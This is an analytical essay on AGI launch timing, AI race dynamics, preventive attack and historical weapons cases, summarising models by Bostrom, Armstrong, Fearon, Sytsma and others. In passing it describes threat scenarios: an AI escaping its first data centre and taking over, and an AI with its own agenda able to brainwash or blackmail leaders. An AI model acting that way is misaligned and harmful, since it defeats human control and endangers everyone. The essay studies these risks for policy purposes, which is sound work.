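Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the time after AGI becomes available into four periods. In most versions of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two periods together cut the risk almost in half.

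The next table shows the best launch date, in years from now, for one of Bostrom's cases, in which AGI is five years away by default and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It gives the date first for developers who can choose only how long to pause once they have AGI, and then for developers who can also build it sooner.

| Risk if launched today | Can only pause | Can also speed up AGI |
|---|---|---|
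| 5% | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The table shows how much that advice depends on the initial risk. On these assumptions, someone who puts that risk at 50% should want AGI immediately, while someone who puts it at 80% shouldn't want to speed it up.

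The pause lengths are weaker evidence than they look. Bostrom's main table of pauses covers eight scenarios at seven levels of initial risk. Some pause is best in 44 of these 56 cases, and in 32 of those the best pause ends after exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, when one of the assumed periods of safety progress ends. Bostrom chose those periods as a plausible picture of how research might go, without data on how fast anyone can make a real AGI safer. The argument for pausing late rather than early is stronger, because it depends only on the assumption that researchers learn more from the actual system than from its predecessors.

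The last version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but more dangerous systems fail the tests more often. In the scenario from the table, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because some systems keep passing. Once tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results, which works better than any launch date fixed in advance.

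### When strength does decide the answer

In Bostrom's timing models, the danger comes from a single launch. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, instead considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, how long society should run such an AI depends greatly on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

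A calculation in the style of Jones's model shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and ignore any preference for having benefits sooner. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as it makes life more than 1% better. Suppose also that a year of life today is worth 5 units and a 10% rise in consumption adds about 0.1 units. If it adds the same amount however rich people become, they should run the AI for 50 years, until a year of life is worth 10 units, and accept a 39% total risk of extinction. If the benefit of a 10% rise instead halves each time consumption doubles, they should stop after six years, with a total risk of about 6%.

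On the second assumption, life can never be worth more than 6 units, so an AI that could make everyone a thousand times richer would be only slightly more attractive than one that could make them ten times richer. On the first assumption, the extra wealth is worth a great deal of risk. If AI also lowers death rates, the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises sharply, presumably because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does.

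A capability's strength can also be a reason to deploy it more slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a technology that spreads from sector to sector while society learns whether it is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't switch back. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later, as years without a disaster make it look safer. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because discovering the danger too late would do more harm.

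A small example shows the effect of irreversibility. Suppose using a technology throughout the economy has a 90% chance of bringing benefits of 10 a year for ten years and a 10% chance of instead doing harm of 50 a year. One year of use in any part of the economy reveals whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. Society can adopt it everywhere now, or try it in a tenth of the economy for a year first.

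| | Adopt everywhere now | Try it in a tenth first |
|---|---|---|
| Users can switch back after a year | 85 | 81 |
| Users can never switch back | 40 | 77 |

The trial nearly doubles the expected value if people can't undo their mistake, but if they can, it wastes most of a year's benefits for little gain.

In Bostrom's model, delaying can cause irreversible losses just as launching can, because people die during the delay. His model also has a single launch, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's has gradual adoption. Their argument for starting small applies best to harms that stay in proportion to use, such as mistakes by AI in hospitals or banks. Starting small offers much less protection against a system that could escape from its first data centre and take over.

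### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's waits are short mainly because individual people die at a rate of 2.5% a year. The yearly risk of human extinction from causes other than AI is much lower. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, Binder weighed the danger of launching only against this background risk. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the background risk would lower it.

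Binder's rule has the same form as the formula above, with an unlimited prize and m as the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, and the other numbers stay the same, the wait lengthens from 6.8 to 19.3 years and the risk at launch falls from 9.1% to 0.4%. So the choice of whose survival to count changes the launch date by more than twelve years, far more than any increase in V above 60 does.

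A rival government may have its own reasons to hurry. If the danger of launching falls by about 10% a year, then under Binder's rule humanity as a whole should wait until the danger is around 1%. By the same reasoning, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the danger fell to about 9%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison using estimates of particular dangers. It starts from a guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is one in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. On those numbers, a year's delay removes about a thousand times as much risk as nuclear war adds, and asteroids and volcanoes add even less. The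 better reason to hurry is that future technologies such as synthetic biology might let many people cause a catastrophe, which a superintelligence with the right goals could help prevent. The one-point figure is very uncertain, but it would have to be hundreds of times too high for nuclear war or natural disasters to justify hurrying.

In Bostrom's basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, even modest concern for future generations can justify a long delay, because waiting reduces existing people's life expectancy fairly little. One reader of the paper reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would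 drop from about 19% to 6%. The same reader found an error in Bostrom's table, which listed a wait of 14.3 years that should have been 31.4.

Bostrom gives only a limited defence of the narrow focus, saying that he doesn't endorse it as the correct view, all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He had planned a companion analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, found this defence inadequate because policymakers may act on the half that Bostrom published. Haggstrom also objected that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

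### The footnote about killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in the models could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Another reader worked out that a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble looks worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

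Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold was meant to show only when launching raises average life expectancy, not when launching is acceptable, and that it does not account for how the gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

This answer covers the 97% figure but not the timing models, in which the best launch date can also carry a high risk. In the reader's example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best launch date in the basic model is then about nine years away, when the chance of extinction is still 32%. Bostrom can fairly say that this too is only a calculation about life expectancy, but such a calculation can't justify a launch by itself.

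The model's rule is to launch when the risk falls to p*. If it gives a three-year delay today, then after a year of safety work the risk will be closer to p* and the remaining wait will be two years. The same reader's second objection was therefore mistaken. The reader had argued that the model would give a three-year delay whenever anyone consulted it, so the launch would never come.

### No single best date, and nobody to set it

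Using an average life expectancy obscures how much the best wait before launch differs between people. In the illustration with V = 1,400, the best wait is 2.3 years for someone with ten years left to live and 8.5 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Haggstrom instead wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence.

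Better medicine could reduce the conflict. If ordinary progress halved the death rate, the average wait in the illustration would rise from 6.9 to 9.6 years. Bostrom calculated how such a breakthrough would lengthen the best pause but, as a commenter complained, didn't estimate how likely one is. That omission favours an early launch, because people lose less by waiting if they might live longer without superintelligence.

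The models also assume that somebody can set the date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret programmes or less careful countries. Computing power could also build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer slows down alone, but such a pause lasts only until a competitor catches up. He estimated the current lead at a few months. That might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause that is best in some of his scenarios, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably need the competitor's agreement.

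## Models of races, leads and preventive attack

A developer that pauses for safety gives up some of its lead, so people who argue about pauses need to know what a lead is worth. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every D months. Then

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

The table applies this to three doubling times. The evaluator METR measured the first two, in early 2025 and late 2026, for the length of software task that AI models can complete. The third is a guess at the doubling time once AI automates AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that progress in AI software now doubles effective computing power about every six months, and that automation could cut this to one or two months.

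| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 | about 17 million |

A leader can therefore become much stronger relative to a follower without getting any further ahead in time.

A measured doubling time is only a rough proxy for strategic strength. An AI that can complete tasks 1.8 times as long isn't 1.8 times as good at winning a war or running an economy. The number of copies a country can run also matters. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on AI deterrence, points out that if AI can do most jobs, the computing power available to run it becomes a main source of economic power, much as labour is today. A country with the second-best model and three times as many chips might get more done than the country with the best model.

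How much a given ratio of strength helps the leader also depends on the contest. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, a ratio of 1.8 gives the leader a 64% chance. If it is proportional to the cube of its strength, the leader's chance is 85%. If an attack works only above some fixed level of strength, a ratio of 1.35 is decisive while only the leader has passed that level, but makes no difference once both sides have.

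### Leads and the length of takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. According to *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary by KatjaGrace (2014), the answer depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and the rest, and a faster takeoff widens that gap. Past technology projects have typically led their closest rivals by a few months to a few years. A project three months ahead will finish before the next one starts if takeoff lasts a week, but several projects will be partway through at once if it lasts twenty years.

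Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, one can end up far ahead if progress accelerates. Suppose capability grows tenfold in the first year of takeoff and a thousandfold in the second. The leader would be about three times as capable as a project six months behind after one year, and about 32 times as capable after two. Bostrom also listed influences that have little to do with takeoff speed, such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments seize the winner's gains.

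Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, which by the formula above require a lead of nearly eight years if capability doubles every seven months, four years if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 13 months if it doubles every month. A developer that already spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold advantage, which is a two-year lead if capability doubles every 3.6 months.

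A reader objected that a project might only have to defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than the economy grows, rather than outproduce the world. Christiano thought a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. But he accepted that a sudden change in what counts as valuable could be dangerous. If AI research capacity became most of the world's wealth almost overnight, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

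In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if progress is gradual. By a soft takeoff he meant roughly an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster, so a one-year lead would be like 10 to 100 years of industrial progress. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

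Any argument of this kind depends on whether the lead stays the same length as progress speeds up. If progress becomes ten times faster and followers also learn to copy ten times faster, the lead L and the doubling time D both shrink tenfold, so the ratio 2^(L/D) doesn't change. A spy who copies the leader's model cuts L almost to zero, however short D is.

### How fast takeoff is and how far it goes

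The speed of a takeoff does not determine how far it goes. In a discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the basic danger of AI with the wrong goals has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. He cares about speed mainly because a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, thought takeoff might last anywhere from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours. He considered how long the best current AI would need to improve itself into something vastly more capable, and guessed that this time halves each year. Going from two years to two hours would take about 13 halvings, or 13 years, so a two-year takeoff would have happened long before a two-hour one became possible.

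Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism doesn't give anyone 95% of its impact, or even 10%. If AI works like that, the systems just short of the critical level will change little, and a small lead at that level could matter a great deal. Christiano expected the earlier systems to be important in themselves, which would give competitors time to notice and invest. He thought the atomic bomb was about as far as one project could jump ahead, and that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars.

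Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, separately estimated how fast and how far AI software would improve if AI fully automated research on it while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their model has three uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The first two mostly determine how fast software improves, and the third determines how far. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the earlier pace would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

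Suppose capability had been doubling every seven months, so that a developer with a three-month lead had 1.35 times its rival's capability. If three years of progress fit into one, the same lead equals nine months at the old pace, and the ratio rises to 2.4. If ten years fit into one, it rises to almost 20.

The estimate of size is the weaker one. The authors interviewed people about how efficient software could become and had reviewers check the results. In a later comment, one author agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the model's range, which makes very dramatic takeoffs more likely. A higher limit matters less to the first few months of a race, when software is still far below it.

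The strongest AI also doesn't necessarily give one country the greatest advantage. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a takeoff driven by software alone from one that also needs better chips and many more factories. They expect a software takeoff to concentrate power in one company or country, because a single developer could carry it out. They expect an industrial takeoff to start more gradually, though it could still become very fast, and to spread power across many countries and industries.

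### When a lead feeds on itself

A lead of fixed length is only one possibility, because the leader may also pull further ahead. Sytsma modelled two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracked the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the competition after the initial head start ends:

change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

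change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

If a is positive, better AI helps build even better AI, and the quality gap grows by itself. If a and d are both negative, each gap would shrink if the other had no effect on it, as followers imitate the leader. The gaps can still grow if b × c is larger than a × d, because wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and better AI attracts more users. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are −0.2 while b and c are 0.9. The leader pulls away because b × c is 0.81 and a × d is only 0.04.

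Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs, regardless of the head start, but longer head starts made extreme cases more common. When investment responded quickly to success, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. The length of the lead therefore affected how unequal the two economies became, but whether the follower could ever catch up depended on the strength of the feedback. The percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the inputs, and the value of a was positive in 96% of the extreme cases.

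The study also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The table shows how often a package of controls on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the hundredfold gap.

| Strength of the controls | AI improves itself (a is positive) | Other extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

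Sytsma concludes that acting early does more than acting more strongly later. The results support this best for self-improving AI, where strong controls worked about 25% of the time if the follower imposed them early and 12% if it imposed them at the fivefold gap. In the other cases, strong controls worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong controls tripled the success rate. There, a follower would gain more from strengthening its controls than from imposing them slightly earlier.

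### How a narrow lead makes developers careless

Leads also affect how safely developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing.

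Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if enmity is 1 and 40% if enmity is 0.5. If enmity is 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

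This model accounts for AI's eventual strength through enmity, e. Enmity is small if losing the race means losing some sales, and close to 1 if it means living under a rival's permanent rule. When e is small, a narrow lead is enough for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combines concerns about strength and timing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and argues that every month of lead matters for safety because the greatest risks come from a tight race.

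Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
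| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but may prefer to be careful if it knows nothing. The model leaves out much of a real race, since it assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But it explains why a lead of months can matter before either side has powerful AI.

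### Why a declining power might attack

A country that expects to lose a race could instead attack before its rival wins. War destroys things both sides want, so both would normally prefer some bargain to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how bargaining can fail when power is shifting. A rising country can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger, nobody can hold it to the promise. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem leads to war when the shift is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

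Suppose two countries dispute a resource that yields 1 unit of value a year. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and the war would leave it worse off by the equivalent of 0.2 units every year afterwards, so fighting now is worth an expected 0.4 units a year. If each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, that adds up to 4 units.

If the declining country waits a year and its chance of winning drops to 52%, fighting then will be worth 3.2 units, or 2.88 in today's terms. The rising country will have no reason to concede more than that. To keep the peace, the rising country has to make up the difference between fighting now and fighting later this year. That difference is 1.12 units, more than the whole resource yields in a year, so the declining country attacks. If the declining country's chance drops by only four points, the difference is 0.76 units and a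 peaceful bargain is possible.

The table shows the share of this year's yield that the rising country would have to hand over if the shift happens at a steady pace.

| Total fall in the chance of winning | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| 20 points | 220% | 76% | 58% |
| 40 points | 400% | 112% | 76% |

Any value above 100% means war. A six-point shift is too small to cause war here, even if it is sudden. A 40-point shift causes war if it takes five years but not if it takes ten. Speed matters only once strength passes a threshold, as in the earlier example of the attacker who needed level 8.

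The declining country may attack even if it is unsure that the shift is coming. If it thinks its rival might build an AI next year that would cut its own chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and that otherwise nothing will change, it attacks once it considers that AI more than about 17% likely. The decision depends on the country's own estimate, so it can start a war even if that estimate is wrong.

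In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash ask whether countries might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival, and what raises or lowers the pressure to do so. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this traps AI policy advisers, because explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world may also give those leaders a reason to attack.

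### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this danger to create stability. They call the resulting balance mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert action and cyberattacks, then with strikes on data centres if those fail. If each country expects this, none has much to gain by racing.

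The threat of preventive attack affects the leader's lead rather than AI's final strength. An attack that sets the leader back six months cuts its advantage by a factor of 1.8 if capability doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. But the rival has to notice the project, decide and act before takeoff ends. If that takes four months, the threat is useless against a three-month takeoff, however strong the resulting AI would be.

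How much the attacker would lose by fighting also matters. In the example above, if the declining country would lose five times the resource's annual yield in a war, it shouldn't attack even if its chance of winning were about to fall to zero overnight. Covert sabotage does the attacker far less harm if nobody retaliates, so it is more tempting than open war, but it might lead to war.

Several replies propose other ways to achieve stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces in the Cold War. Their proposal conflicts with MAIM, which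 deters a race only if each side's data centres stay vulnerable.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller had earlier listed three ways to prevent such attacks. A country can protect its facilities so that an attack will probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering rivals something, such as access to the technology. Threats of retaliation are least convincing against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

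Fearon, who helped create the theory of preventive war, argued in the same collection that AGI won't shift power between nuclear-armed countries nearly enough to justify an attack. A country with enough secure nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even after losing every battle. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, yet neither country could safely invade it. AGI would have to enable a near-perfect disarming strike or a near-perfect defence to change that.

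A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right in a plan nobody can test in advance. The defender could respond with decoys, systems disconnected from outside networks, or submarines in deep lakes. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop weapons smuggled into the country. Fearon says his argument doesn't depend critically on when AGI arrives, though earlier arrival could cause more panic.

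This is the best reason to care about strength before timing. If no level of AI can overcome nuclear weapons, a lead of two years gives no more power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of two weeks. But Fearon's argument is about invasion and coercion on vital matters. He accepts that an early user of AGI might gain an advantage in a conventional war, for example over Taiwan, because the defender would need time to disperse its forces or adopt the same technology. He sets aside AI with its own agenda and admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. If such an AI were built, it would matter who got it first.

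Even if Fearon is right, leaders may disagree with him, and their beliefs can change quickly during a race. Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether speed helps. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell what capabilities their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make developers cut corners on safety and security. In *Racing to the Precipice*, openness about capabilities usually makes developers less careful, so the openness that prevents a mistaken attack might also cause an accident.

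### Simulation games

The formal models assume that countries calculate correctly, but people who play the same roles in a game can make mistakes. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, they choose policies and research projects and respond to crises, and facilitators decide the outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

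The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world and unexpected crises change the course of AI development. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal. This fits the formula for leads, because a team that can steal its rival's work doesn't need to catch up through research.

The games can reveal moves that a modeller wouldn't think of and show how an agreement might break down, but not how likely any of this is. The players aren't heads of government, nobody dies if they choose badly, and the designers and facilitators decide in advance roughly how fast AI improves and what it can do. A small lead may prove decisive in a game only because of how they set it up. To find out whether timing or strength affects players more, the facilitators would have to assign similar groups at random to versions with different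 leads and different final capabilities, and compare how often each group raced, cooperated or attacked.

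## Historical cases of early, late and unused advantages

Real wars are a harsher test of early and late advantages than simulation games. British radar in 1940 was crude but ready for use. In 1944, Germany had the first operational jet fighter and the first long-range ballistic missile, but still lost the war. The table compares four wartime capabilities by when each was ready, when one side had effectively won the contest, and how strong the capability was. The dates in the third column are partly a matter of judgement.

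| Capability | Ready | Contest, and when one side had effectively won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Chain Home radar | September 1939 | Air defence of Britain, September 1940 | Could detect high-flying bombers about 80 miles away |
| German Me 262 jet fighter | Summer 1944 | Control of the air over western Europe, spring 1944 | About 100 mph faster than Allied escort fighters |
| German V-2 missile | September 1944 | War in western Europe, summer 1944 | Impossible to shoot down, but carried only a one-tonne warhead |
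| American atomic bomb | July 1945 | War with Germany, May 1945; war with Japan, August 1945 | Equal to 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes of TNT |

### Radar, jets, rockets and the atomic bomb

In February 1935, British engineers first showed that radio waves could detect a bomber. When war began in September 1939, about 20 Chain Home radar stations were operating along the coast. The stations needed masts more than 100 metres tall and couldn't track aircraft that had passed inland. Germany's Freya radar was more precise than Chain Home and easier to move. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the British work, advised giving the armed forces the third-best equipment because the second-best comes too late and the best never comes.

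Britain's radar in 1940 was not the best possible, but it gave fighters enough time to meet German bombers. A raid detected 80 miles away and flying at 180 miles an hour took about 27 minutes to arrive, while British fighters needed roughly 15 to 20 minutes to receive orders, take off and climb to the bombers' height. Lookouts who first saw the bombers ten miles away would have given the fighters just over three minutes. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain indefinitely on 17 September 1940. Radar was only one of the reasons, but a much better set in 1942 would have been too late to help in that battle.

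The Me 262, a German jet fighter, first flew on jet power in July 1942 but did not enter combat until the summer of 1944. By then the Allies controlled the air over western Europe and had landed in Normandy. Germany built about 1,400 of the jets but seldom had more than 200 in combat units. Their engines wore out after 10 to 25 hours, and fuel and trained pilots were running short. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944.

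Engine problems delayed the jet more than Hitler's wish for it to carry bombs, which people often blame. Designers had to reduce the amount of scarce metals in the engines, and mass production began only in 1944. Germany could probably have had the jet in service in 1943 only by accepting fewer and even less reliable aircraft.

The V-2 also arrived late, but having it earlier might not have helped Germany much. Germany fired about 3,000 of them in the seven months from September 1944, delivering roughly 3,000 tonnes of explosive. German bombers had dropped more than 40,000 tonnes on Britain in 1940 and 1941 without forcing it to surrender. Two more years of V-2 attacks at the same rate would have added only about 10,000 tonnes. The missile was a great technical advance, but with a warhead of about one tonne it was too weak to decide the war at any date.

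The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test on 16 July, so the bomb came too late to be used against it. The United States instead used atomic bombs to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan and an American blockade had crippled the Japanese economy.

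### What famous cases leave out

These cases show how timing can matter, but not how often it does. People call the Me 262 late because they know when Germany surrendered, which nobody knew in 1942. If the war had lasted until 1947, the same jet might now be known as a weapon that arrived just in time.

The two dates in the table also affect each other. With a thousand reliable jets in 1943, Germany might have kept the Allies from winning control of the air by the spring of 1944. The contest would then have lasted longer, and a weapon that now looks late might have arrived in time.

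Less famous cases suggest different conclusions. In 1940, some British airfields had rockets that trailed long cables to catch low-flying bombers. They were ready in time for the Battle of Britain but brought down hardly any aircraft, so few people remember them.

A later use of radar supports the view that strength matters more. By the autumn of 1942, many German submarines carried receivers that picked up the radar of approaching aircraft, which gave the crews time to dive. In March 1943, Allied aircraft began hunting them with a new radar that worked at a wavelength of ten centimetres, which the receivers couldn't detect. Germany lost about 40 submarines that May. The new radar was only one cause, since the Allies also had more escort ships, longer-range aircraft and decoded German messages. But the weaker radar they already had in service was no longer good enough.

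A fairer test would start with a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every major weapon the great powers began developing between 1935 and 1940. Historians could then work out what share failed because they were late, because they were weak, or for other reasons, which four well-known examples can't show.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This four-year lead in the most destructive weapon ever built does not seem to have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and communist armies won most of China.

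One explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a reference work on American historical statistics, gives higher figures.

| Year | Bombs, official figures | Total explosive power, megatons | Bombs, Gartner's table |
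|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but in both, the US nuclear arsenal was small for most of the monopoly. In both, more than half of the 1949 total had been added since 1948.

American military planners wanted far more atomic bombs than the country had. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. By the official figures, the country passed the lower number in 1949 and the higher one in 1952. In July 1947, planners proposed dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, assuming that 100 to 200 were available. The true number was so secret that the planners didn't know it, and President Truman was shocked when he learned how small it was.

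Even 34 bombs might not have won a war. The planners expected them to kill or injure about a million people, but the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million in the war with Germany and had kept fighting. American intelligence thought that the Soviet army could overrun most of western Europe in 45 days. The United States might therefore have destroyed Soviet cities and still lost the countries it wanted to protect.

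The bombs were also hard to deliver. They were stored as components, and a trained team needed two days to assemble each bomb, but the wartime teams had gone home. At the start of 1948, the air force had 32 working bombers able to carry the main type of bomb and six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for a return flight.

In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio. His crews flew at night and at combat altitude, using maps from 1938, which were still better than their maps of the Soviet Union. In two-thirds of the 303 simulated attacks, the bomb would have landed more than 7,000 feet from the target. The average error was 10,000 feet, far enough to leave the target undamaged.

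That same month, the military chiefs approved Trojan, a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, though the head of the air force said it lacked the means to carry the plan out.

The third explanation is political restraint. In May 1948, Truman asked for a plan to resist a Soviet attack without atomic bombs, in case an international agreement outlawed them or the American public opposed their use for aggression. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, later told the military chiefs to ignore the request. In September, the National Security Council allowed the armed forces to plan for atomic war but left any decision to use the bomb to the president. Some Americans wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but the US government never adopted the idea.

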